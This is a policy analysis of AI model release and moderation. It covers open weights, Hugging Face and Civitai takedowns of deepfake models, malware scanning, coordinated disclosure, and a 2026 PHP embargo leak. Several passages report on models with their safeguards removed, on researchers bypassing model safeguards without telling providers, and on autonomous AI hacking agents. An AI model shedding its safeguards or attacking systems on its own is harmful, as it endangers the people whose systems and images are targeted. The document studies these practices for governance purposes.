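Even a large company can publish a model card with little detail. Blumenthal and Hawley complained that LLaMA's card and paper contained little about how Meta had tested the model for abuse, while OpenAI had documented its closed models at greater length. People who download weights need this information more than people who use a hosted model, because they have to provide their own safeguards.

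Hugging Face could require a section on risks before it lists a model, and software could check that the section exists. The NeurIPS impact statements suggest that nearly everyone would write something, but much of it would be generic. Ranking models with good model cards higher in search results might work better, because developers want users to find their models. Popular models already tend to have longer cards, but well-known developers may have more staff to write them, so the correlation doesn't show that a better card attracts users.

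### The argument over open weights

Whether hubs should encourage gates depends on whether open release does more good than harm. Supporters of open release point first to independent scrutiny. A researcher who has the weights can examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later, without the developer's permission. The two senators acknowledged in their letter to Meta that many experts think a larger community can find and fix more vulnerabilities.

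Open weights also let people use AI where a hosted service wouldn't suit them. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can train a model to handle it better. But few organisations can run the largest models. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that what a small hospital can use depends on its hardware, its staff and whether someone has made a smaller version of the model.

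Supporters also argue that open weights make the world less dependent on a few firms. Download records partly support this claim. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of Hugging Face downloads before late 2022, and their share has since fallen sharply. But concentration rose again in 2025, when two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, accounted for 14% of recent downloads.

The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that the developer of a closed model can try to block people who misuse it, while restrictions on an open one are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Closed models can be misused too, and the senators cited reports of criminals using ChatGPT for malware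 and phishing. But OpenAI can respond by closing an account or improving a filter, which a developer can't do for a copy on someone else's computer.

Much of the disagreement is about what else is available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* examines which groups a restriction would slow down, which depends on how soon each could get an adequate substitute. In coding, good substitutes already exist. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo in December, it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Ergo 74.2% on DeepSWE, a coding test. Two leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 71%. Restricting downloads of another coding model of that standard would mostly inconvenience honest users.

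On a test of scientific work reported in the same announcement, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9% and the best open model scored 35.7%. An open release that closed such a gap would give people a capability they couldn't already download. Restricting access is more worthwhile in that case, particularly if the capability could help someone cause serious harm.

However, a weakness of the argument from substitutes is that every developer can say someone else will soon release a similar model, and if they all act on that prediction, it comes true. Journals had the same problem with the horsepox paper, because it needed only one editor willing to publish it.

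Some recent proposals would restrict only the most capable models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* would allow open release for its two lower tiers but not for the top one. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that if a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, its developer could offer downloads only to researchers with verified credentials, or let them work with the model without receiving the weights. Another option is staged release, which OpenAI carried out over eight months for GPT-2. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for only eleven days before publishing the weights, which gave outsiders far less time to find problems.

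Limiting downloads to approved researchers would preserve some independent scrutiny, but a developer that controlled approval could turn away researchers who had embarrassed it before, or take months to answer them. An outside body could choose the researchers instead, as IBBIS does for the protein data, but developers would have to agree to this.

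## Removing models from hosting platforms

A gate helps only if it is in place before people download a model, and most uploads have none. Hubs therefore depend heavily on later measures: hiding a model, labelling it, blocking downloads or deleting it. These affect only the hub's own copy.

### From a complaint to a deletion

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy bans all sexual content involving minors, and sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows. Before uploading a model, users must take steps to minimise the risk of someone using it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

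Anyone who thinks a model on Hugging Face breaks the rules can report it from a menu on the model's page. As Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains, the user picks a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describes the problem, which opens a public discussion. According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, when the community flags a model as high risk, staff consider making it less visible in feeds and trending lists, asking its owner to gate it or make it private, or disabling access. A "Not For All Audiences" label shows visitors a warning that they can click past. The current policy also lets staff suspend accounts, and uploaders can dispute a decision by email or through a certified outside body.

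Public reports let everyone see the accusation and the reply. But a woman who finds a model built to imitate her may not want to start a public thread about it.

GitHub and Civitai had weaker procedures when Gorwa and Veale examined them in 2023. GitHub had removed copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, in 2019, but several were back on the site four years later. Civitai used Amazon's image-recognition software to check uploaded pictures and had people review new images from any model marked as representing a real person. Uploaders seem to have decided whether to mark their own models, so they could avoid this review by leaving a model unmarked.

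### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator can't decide whether a model breaks a rule by looking at its file, as they could with a photograph, because the file is a long list of numbers. Gorwa and Veale identify two problems that this creates.

A model can contain illegal material that nobody can see. Language models memorise some of their training data. Researchers found that GPT-J, an open model from 2021, had memorised at least 1% of its training data and could reproduce passages when given the words that came before them. British law on child abuse images also covers data that someone could convert into such an image, so some image generators might be illegal to possess even if nobody has used them.

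A model is a tool, so the harm it causes depends on how people use it. A hub could judge a model by its intended use, by misuse that has already happened, or by what it could do. Intended use is the simplest to check because staff can read the title and description, but an uploader can easily make these sound innocent. The hub has to monitor what happens elsewhere to learn about actual misuse, and someone has to test the model to learn what it could do.

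GitHub had already struggled with this over hacking tools. In 2021 it removed code that showed how to exploit flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, while hackers were attacking the same flaws. Security researchers were angry because they normally publish such code once a fix exists, and because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then drafted a rule against tools that support ongoing attacks. After consulting users, it adopted a narrower rule against using GitHub's own servers to deliver malware during an attack. GitHub can observe that kind of misuse itself, so it no longer had to predict how others might use a file.

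### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had to make this judgement in public over GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J that Kilcher had trained on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. His bots had already written over 30,000 posts there when he released a video about the model on 3 June 2022. The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, reports that Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, pointed out the same day that Hugging Face was hosting the model.

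The argument continued on the model's page, in *Decision to Post*, a thread opened by KCramer. Oakden-Rayner wanted researchers to apply for access and sign an agreement, as they do for medical data. Kilcher asked for one concrete harm that people couldn't already cause with GPT-2 or GPT-J. The Gradient answered that he had done much of the work for anyone who wanted a hate-speech bot.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied that after much internal debate the company had decided to keep GPT-4chan up, as long as it carried warnings and nobody could try it out on the page. Other users objected that downloading was the real danger, because someone with the files could automate thousands of posts. One suggested disabling access until Hugging Face had finished its gating feature. Another noted that people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times. Hugging Face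 rushed out the feature and switched it on for GPT-4chan, but soon disabled access altogether. Its staff explained that they couldn't find a gate or licence that would limit the model to research.

By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, so roughly 70% of the downloads came before the gate. Several people had also posted copies elsewhere. Starting with the mildest measure was fair to Kilcher, but it left the files open when interest was highest. He had contacted Hugging Face before the release, and a staff member later wrote that they probably should have asked him to wait, which would have done more than anything the company did afterwards.

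The removal may still have discouraged imitators, and so may the statement of condemnation that hundreds of researchers signed later that month. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray offered new models trained on 4chan posts and said the reason was that nobody had made a serious one for a long time. The models are available on Hugging Face, although their training data leaves out the board that Kilcher used.

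### Counting models of real people

Models that imitate real people, often for sexual images, are a much larger problem than GPT-4chan, which was a single model that a few thousand people argued about. They are also the best available test of whether removal works.

Most deepfake models are small add-on files called LoRAs (low-rank adaptations) rather than complete models. A LoRA adjusts a general image generator so that it produces one particular face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that people could make one from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

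They first counted every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", and found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The count covers models of identifiable people, whether or not anyone used them to make sexual images. About 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and very few had an explicit tag, but uploaders had reason to avoid explicit tags because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people.

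Hawkins and colleagues sampled 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, all based on two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They left out rarely downloaded models and judged by hand, from names and descriptions, which ones imitated a real person. For ethical reasons, they generated no images. About 2,080 models did imitate a real person, and 96% of these depicted women. Such models made up 18% of the Civitai sample and 4% of the Hugging Face sample. Part of that gap arose because the Civitai sample contained only LoRAs, and most deepfake models are LoRAs.

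The two hubs also had different rules. Hugging Face banned any content published without the consent of the people it represented, while Civitai's rules mainly covered the pictures on its pages. A Civitai user could therefore upload a model of an actress and illustrate it with modest portraits, even if people who downloaded the model could use it to make explicit images of her.

### Civitai's ban

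Civitai changed its rules under pressure from payment companies. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. On 22 May it banned all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), described this as a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment partners. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

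Years of criticism in the press had not achieved this. Under the compliance model, Civitai stood to lose its ability to take payments, which was worth far more to it than these models. The individual uploaders had much less at stake. Hawkins and colleagues found that they had received only about $1,500 in tips in total, so few can have been uploading models for the money.

Users had started organising an archive before the ban took effect. Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" to retrieve their files, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's written rule was stricter than Civitai's, but it evidently didn't stop them. After press investigations, Hugging Face removed some of the tools for making sexual deepfakes, but Transformer's *Hugging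 Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in 2026 that many others remained.

Other copies went to an archive site with little moderation. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models made for harmful purposes, traced a group of these models from Civitai to the archive site. It found that 79% had arrived on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The study suggests that developers may have been choosing a new platform, but so many uploads on one day look more like bulk copying by one person or program, possibly without the original developers' involvement.

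Pressure from payment companies can also reach the hubs that users move to. Many of Civitai's creators had moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site, but in July 2025 it temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. A few payment companies thus had much the same effect on competing hubs as an agreement between the hubs would have had. Preprint servers would have to negotiate such an agreement to refuse the same papers, since payment companies have no leverage over an archive that takes no payments.

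### Whether downloads fell

Copies of the models were still available after Civitai banned them. The ban could still have reduced their use, because many people who would download something from a popular site won't look for it on an obscure one. Civitai was also unusually convenient, with sample pictures and filters that Hugging Face lacked.

It is still unknown whether downloads across all hosts fell after the May 2025 ban. Hawkins and colleagues reported 14.9 million downloads over 26 months before the ban, or about 570,000 a month, but nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the period since.

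*Monet* comes closest, with an average of 23,023 downloads per harmful model on the archive and 1,549 on Civitai. The difference may not mean that the ban made matters worse, because the archive's figures may include downloads from before the models moved, and whoever copied the models may have preferred popular ones. The averages also don't show how many downloads there were in total.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) looked at models that 4chan users recommended to one another for making fake nudes. Nearly all the links led to one archive, and 63% of the models shared there had been deleted from their original platform at least once but were still available. This figure doesn't measure what share of deleted models survive, because people link to an archive for what other sites have removed, and a model that disappeared completely couldn't be in the sample.

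*It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 4chan users mentioned tools and files for making such images more often in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban, and described this as possible displacement. The increase was brief, perhaps because people soon found what they wanted or gave up.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) is more discouraging. It followed posts on three websites after a new US law, the closure of a large deepfake site and Civitai's changes. Activity moved between sites but showed no overall slowdown. In one year, each of the three sites had more posts and contributors than the closed site had in its seven years. But the study measured posting, and someone who downloaded a model in 2024 can keep making images with it indefinitely, so downloads could have fallen sharply without affecting posting for some time.

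The ban probably helps people most if nobody has made a model of them yet. Civitai had let users offer bounties for models of particular people. An abuser who wants a model of a former partner won't find one in an archive of celebrity models, so without a hub he has to make it himself or find someone who will. Fifteen minutes of computing isn't much of an obstacle to someone determined, but making a model also takes some skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* similarly argues from the surviving copies that platforms should focus on preventing publication rather than deleting models later.

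### Malicious files and dangerous capabilities

Hubs already check every upload for malicious code. Some model formats can carry code that runs as soon as a user opens the file, so an attacker could disguise a virus as a translation model. Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to scan models, and users can see the results before downloading a model, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

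A scanner can look for suspicious instructions in a model's files without running the model or knowing its purpose. It will miss some well-hidden code and raise some false alarms, but an expert can usually settle a dispute by reading the code. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to hide a virus in a model, so a hub can block an infected model without much debate.

Software can't find dangerous capabilities this way. A language model's weights don't show whether it could plan a cyberattack, so someone has to run it on test tasks, perhaps for hours, and judge the results. ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026) puts the number of models on Hugging Face at three million. At a hypothetical $500 per model, testing them all would cost $1.5 billion, and testing the 2,000 or so models added each day would cost another $1 million a day.

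Tags are easy to search but a poor basis for deciding which models to remove. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. It could find the other tagged models in seconds, but the tag only indicates that a model won't refuse a request, and many small models are too weak to help a serious attacker. If Hugging Face banned the tags, uploaders would post the models without them.

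### Testing only some models

A hub could prioritize its most-downloaded models for safety tests instead of testing every model. Hugging Face already writes fuller documentation for its most-downloaded models. The 2,875 popular models that Longpre and colleagues labelled accounted for about half of all downloads. Testing them at $500 each would cost about $1.4 million, roughly a thousandth of the cost of testing the whole site.

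In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European watchdog, tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven of them undressed a woman in an image in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). France's children's commissioner then referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). These tools were apps that run on Hugging Face's own site. If staff switch one off, nobody can use it there, so removal works better for apps than for downloadable files.

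Choosing models by download count means acting only after many people already have the files, and it misses harmful models that never become popular. In Hawkins and colleagues' sample, the models of real people on Hugging Face averaged about 400 downloads a month, and a model of a private individual might ruin her life with only three downloads.

Choosing models by capability solves the timing problem for large releases, because few organisations can train a leading model and a hub could ask them to submit their models for testing before releasing the files. The hub could also apply the result to modified versions, since removing a model's safeguards doesn't usually make it much more capable. One test might then cover hundreds of those 6,500 models, although further training on specialised data could add abilities the original lacked.

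Neither approach would find most deepfake models. For those, a hub would do better to check names and require evidence of consent before publication, as Hawkins and colleagues propose. They also suggest banning repeat offenders. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the models they counted, though half of the uploaders had posted only one.

### Who pays and who decides

Even a limited programme of tests needs specialists. Gorwa and Veale argue that hubs can't and shouldn't analyse every model for every harm, and that outsiders will have to do some of the work. They propose "evidence packs", standard forms that set out what a complainant must show about a model's potential for harm or its misuse elsewhere. These would save staff time and make complaints easier to compare, but they would also shift work to complainants, which a victim of deepfakes is less equipped to do than a record company.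 A pack that shows how a model helps with a cyberattack would itself be hazardous, so it shouldn't be posted in a public thread.

A stronger objection is that a company would decide which research tools people can have. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently made China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing. Staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited political activities. In 2021 China had asked GitHub to remove similar programs, but many stayed accessible in Europe. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face left singing models of Joe Biden online. Staff may simply have been responding to complaints, but that would give governments and companies that complain a great deal of influence. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face adds another difficulty, because Nvidia publishes its own models and would be judging its competitors' work.

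Better procedures would answer part of this objection. In 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after the American recording industry complained. It restored the program after legal advice and public protest, then set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar claims. Few hubs could afford such a fund, but any of them could publish the reasons for a removal and have someone other than the original moderator hear any appeal.

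Fair procedure normally means warning people before acting, but warning that a model will be removed gives everyone time to copy it. Civitai's users had about a month between the first restrictions and the full ban. A hub could avoid this by suspending downloads as soon as it receives a credible complaint, hearing the uploader within a few days and restoring the files if the complaint fails. A suspension of a few days would harm a wrongly accused developer much less than permanent deletion. But a competitor could abuse the system by filing a false complaint on the day of a big release. Hugging Face already makes complainants confirm that their information is truthful, and it could also suspend the accounts of those who lie.

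## Reporting flaws before publishing them

In coordinated disclosure, security researchers tell a company about a flaw before they tell the public, so that the company has time to fix it. Advance warning is the purpose of this practice, whereas it makes a hub's removal of a model less effective. Software companies adopted coordinated disclosure without a law or a gatekeeper to enforce it, which makes it an encouraging precedent for AI safety norms. But AI now finds flaws much faster than people did, and the practice came under strain in 2026.

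### From private report to publication

Google has a team called Project Zero that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Google Project Zero (2019) publishes its rules, which it last updated in July 2025. They work as follows:

1. The team sends a detailed technical description to the vendor, meaning the company or open-source project responsible for the software. The report warns that the details will become public in 90 days.
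2. Within about a week, the team announces that the report exists. It names the vendor, the product, the date and the deadline, but gives no technical details.
3. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks whether the flaw is real. If it refuses to fix the flaw, the team publishes the details.
4. The vendor prepares a fix. If it commits to releasing one shortly after the deadline, the team may allow up to 14 more days.
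5. If the fix comes in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users can install the update first. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline.

If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

The early announcement in the second step is a trial that Willis (2025) introduced because fixes often get stuck between companies. A chip maker may repair its driver while the phone makers that use the chip don't know they have an update to pass on. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list included a report to Apple dated 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

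Vendors usually meet the deadline. Between February 2015, when the team introduced the 14-day extension, and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. The team published the remaining 60, or 3%, without a fix. Its totals imply that before the extension existed it published 35 of 204 flaws (17%) unfixed. The extension explains most of this drop, since 15.5% of the later flaws also missed the original 90 days.

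### Why vendors comply

A conference has power over authors because it can refuse to publish their work, but people who find flaws can publish without anyone's permission, which gives them power over vendors.

In the compliance model, c is the vendor's cost of producing a fix, and L is the harm to its customers and reputation if the details come out before the fix. The vendor can't reduce L by going to another venue. The team publishes on schedule and had made exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases, so p is close to 1.

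Before Google's Project Zero set a deadline, its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under the deadline, one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team chose these examples itself, and vendors had other reasons to speed up, such as a growing number of attacks. But without the deadline, vendors that used to ignore some reports probably wouldn't have started fixing nearly all of them within 104 days. A doctoral student who sets the same deadline may get a slower response than Google does.

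One objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers the people who use the software. Project Zero replies that it usually publishes only one part of what an attack needs, and that anyone able to supply the rest could probably have built a similar attack anyway. This was a good answer when turning a description into a working attack took skills that few people had, but AI has weakened it by making that work faster.

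The 30 days after a fix also protect users less than they used to, because attackers can study the fix. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes an emergency update to the website software WordPress on 17 July 2026. About 90 minutes later, attackers were using the flaw it fixed, before most administrators had read the warning.

The deadline also puts pressure only on vendors. Project Zero's rules apply only to Project Zero, so they don't penalize other finders who post a flaw immediately or sell it to criminals.

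### What differs for AI models

A software vendor can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code, then confirm the fix with a test. An AI developer whose model gives dangerous answers to certain requests can retrain it or add a filter, but a slightly different request may still get a dangerous answer. This makes it unclear when a developer has met a 90-day deadline or when the 30 days for installing the fix should begin. With open weights, even a good fix won't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

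A flaw in one company's model may also exist in its competitors' models. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, gives this as a reason for a unified reporting process. A tester who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed, but each extra company that hears about the flaw could leak it.

Whoever finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. A chatbot may combine one company's model with another's filter and a third's website. If someone has modified an open model and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the original developer may have no control over the version with the flaw.

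Testers also face legal risks. According to Bugcrowd, another company that organises security testing, AI providers' terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a broad reading of these terms can discourage people from looking for flaws. Many software companies address this with a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow agreed rules.

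### The 2025 proposal for AI flaw reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI. The Knight Institute's *Responsible AI regulation supporting independent researchers* summarises the proposal's three parts as protection for researchers, better reporting and infrastructure for coordination.

Under the proposal, a tester who found a flaw would describe it on a standard form and send it to the developer under a safe harbour. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to other developers with the same flaw and help decide when to publish. This would address testers' legal risk and their uncertainty about where to send reports. It wouldn't make models easier to patch, but the centre could learn which fixes had worked if it heard from several developers.

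The existing process for reporting flaws was poor. Longpre told Stanford HAI, in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, that people either emailed the developer about a flaw and heard no more, or shamed the company on social media. His team planned to build a prototype website for reports and was talking to partners about piloting the centre.

There is little public sign that developers have adopted the proposal as a whole. HackerOne had already supported a programme in which Anthropic paid people for finding flaws in its safeguards. Such a programme gives testers permission to look for flaws and somewhere to report them, but it covers only one developer, which sets the rules. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), an audit of research on AI hacking agents, still called for a common practice for reporting ways around models' safeguards. AI companies have moved faster on flaws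 in other people's software, which OpenAI and Anthropic now help find and report. People who find flaws in AI models have no shared system for reporting them.

The threat of publication is probably also weaker against AI developers than against software vendors. A company may well change suppliers if it learns that a flaw lets attackers into its servers, but a user is unlikely to stop using a chatbot because someone tricked it into giving a bad answer. Testers may also lose their accounts if they publish, which makes the threat less believable.

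### Disclosure as a condition of acceptance

Security conferences can influence people who find flaws but aren't bound by Project Zero's deadline. Researchers want to publish new attacks, and a conference can require them to warn the vendor first. The requirement matters because publishing can itself do harm, for instance by giving attackers a new tool or method (*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, 2025).

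Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences. USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), CCS and NDSS are the field's leading meetings, and EuroS&P and AsiaCCS are regional counterparts of S&P and CCS. In the table, "conditional" means the rule applies only to some papers or the conference merely encourages the practice.

| Conference | Titled ethics section | Analysis of benefits and harms | Mitigations | Possible misuse | Coordinated disclosure |
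|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | required | required | required | conditional | conditional |
| IEEE S&P | required | conditional | conditional | not listed | conditional |
| CCS | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| NDSS | conditional | required | conditional | not listed | conditional |
| EuroS&P | not listed | required | not listed | not listed | not listed |
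| AsiaCCS | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |

Any requirement for coordinated disclosure is conditional, because most papers contain no new vulnerability to report. All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper for poor handling of ethics, even AsiaCCS, which gives authors only a sentence or two on the subject. A rule that vague leaves much to reviewers' discretion and makes it hard for authors to know how to comply.

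USENIX, which runs the USENIX Security conference, has the strictest rules. In 2025 it required authors to consider ethics but didn't make them follow its detailed guidelines. For 2026, it required a separate appendix discussing research ethics and said it would desk-reject any paper without one. Authors must identify the people their work affects, weigh the harms and explain their decision to go ahead, although USENIX lets them justify a different approach in the final version. CCS refers authors to the same policy.

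Authors will almost certainly write the appendix because, as with the NeurIPS checklist, anyone can see whether it is there. USENIX does not strictly require them to mitigate harm, since they may instead list the risks they have left open. A rule that authors must warn the vendor is easier to enforce than one that they must predict or mitigate harm. They can submit the dated warning with names removed to keep the review anonymous, and the vendor can contradict them later if they invented it.

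These rules and the similar advice in the NeurIPS Code of Ethics are of little use when the owner of a flawed model has no disclosure procedure, so the conferences' rules and Longpre's proposal depend on each other.

### What 54 papers on hacking agents reported

Happe and Cito also examined how researchers handle particularly hazardous work, looking at 54 papers published between 2023 and 2026 that present AI agents able to attack computer systems by themselves. The agents are intended for testers whom a company hires to find weaknesses in its systems, but criminals could use them against anyone.

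Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers in an academic database and 19 more, mostly preprints, by following citations to two early papers. Happe coded each paper on eleven dimensions and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers separately, and both authors reviewed every disagreement.

| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one measure to protect the experiment | 49 | 91% |
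| Some discussion of ethics | 37 | 69% |
| Recognition that others could misuse the agent | 31 | 57% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| A deliberate bypass of a model's safeguards | 9 | 17% |
| Telling the provider about such a bypass | 0 | 0% |

Most teams took precautions to stop the agent from damaging their laboratory or escaping from it. Far fewer did anything to protect people from attackers who might use the agent. Half of the papers came with the agent's code or prompts.

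The 15% figure depends on a strict definition. Happe and Cito counted a measure as concrete if the authors disclosed a flaw, withheld or restricted their code for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI agents. Counting general security advice as well raises the share to 33%. Another 23 papers didn't say whether their code was available. If general advice counts and all 23 teams kept their code private to prevent misuse, the share rises to 70%. The true figure is probably well below that, since many researchers never get round to releasing code.

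The nine papers with unreported bypasses are a small sample, and Happe and Cito could see only what authors wrote. Some teams may have told the provider without mentioning it in the paper, or used a method so well known that a report would have been pointless. Three other papers described contacting a provider about dangerous abilities they had observed. The only paper to describe a new flaw in ordinary software said its authors had told the vendor. One case proves very little, but it fits the idea that researchers treat software flaws as something to report and safeguard bypasses as a step in setting up the experiment.

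Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit can't show that those rules failed, but it provides a baseline for judging them later. Only 37% of the papers had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and S&P now require, but few authors had been asked for one. Happe and Cito expect the new rules to mostly increase documentation, because testing an agent in an isolated laboratory with known attacks triggers neither a disclosure requirement nor an ethics board review. The NeurIPS impact statements support this prediction, since most authors wrote about harm when asked but very few reduced it.

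Preprints did no worse than papers in the academic database, and they discussed ethics and misuse about one and a half times as often, although with so few papers the difference could be chance. Peer review without a specific rule therefore seems to have added little. Repeating the audit on papers submitted under the 2026 rules would show whether a specific rule adds more.

### The PHP leak

In October 2026, coordinated disclosure was needed to protect a large part of the web for ten weeks, and it almost succeeded. The programming language PHP runs on about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how researchers found two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

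A developer had noticed the first signs of one of the PHP flaws in 2024. Work stalled for months because nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team, made up largely of volunteers, decided by consensus. No outsider had set a deadline. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure. On 11 August 2026, Calif, a security firm auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme, showed that an attack was possible, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. The team then made the fix its top priority.

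PHP's developers distribute source code, which other organisations package for users. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that the fix had to go through several versions of Linux and ready-made server packages. The PHP team also warned firewall companies so that they could block attacks on sites that updated late. The packagers and firewall companies all needed to know about the flaws before the planned announcement on 22 October.

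On 20 October a forum user wrote that an announcement about two severe PHP flaws was coming. The post spread, and a security firm then confirmed that the flaws were real (Threat Landscape, *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early*, 2026). The user later said they hadn't known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP released the fixes a day early, 71 days after Calif reported the flaws. Chainguard, a company that had received the fixes in advance, published patched software more than six hours before everyone else, so attackers could study it while most sites were still exposed.

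Chainguard's chief executive argued that reports of attacks justified breaking the embargo. Barnes, in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026), replied that those reports didn't hold up. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out and three days before the forum post. Either someone had leaked the details privately or an attacker had found the flaw independently, so the flaw was no longer fully secret.

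Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline while they waited to update (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The feared wave of attacks mostly didn't come, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. The ten weeks of secrecy probably explains much of this, because the fixes and firewall rules were ready when the news broke, and a leak in August would have been far worse.

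The formula for leaks of gated weights applies here too. Using invented figures, if 300 people know a secret and each has a one in 1,000 chance of letting it out, the chance of a leak is about 26%. Partly for this reason, Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with anyone but the vendor. PHP's developers had to tell others about their flaw because they couldn't deliver the fix alone.

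The case also makes Project Zero's early announcements look riskier. The team argues that attackers learn nothing useful from hearing that a product has a flaw, since all complex software has flaws. That is reasonable for a routine notice, but the forum post also revealed that the PHP flaws were extremely severe and that a fix was two days away, so attackers knew a search would be worth the effort. As AI makes searching easier, even a product's name alone may become a useful hint.

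### More reports than maintainers can handle

Project Zero's deadline works when vendors could fix a flaw but would rather spend their time on something else. It doesn't help when there aren't enough people to do the work. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) that a review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers.

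Only 4% of the total was therefore marked as fixed. Maintainers didn't necessarily ignore the rest, since some reports may have been only days old and a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. A fair comparison with Project Zero would follow each report for 90 days.

Even so, there are too many open reports for the threat of publication to make vendors comply. To clear 4,866 reports in 90 days, maintainers would together have to fix 54 a day. Project Zero published only 60 unfixed flaws in ten years, few enough that each one embarrassed its vendor without helping attackers much. Publishing thousands at once would help attackers enormously, but if Anthropic let the deadlines pass without publishing, maintainers would learn to disregard them.

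Reports also take time to check. Between July and late October 2026, PHP's security team issued 15 official vulnerability notices and worked through more than 100 other reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a member of the small team reads every report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict. AI helps sort the reports, but people still write the fixes.

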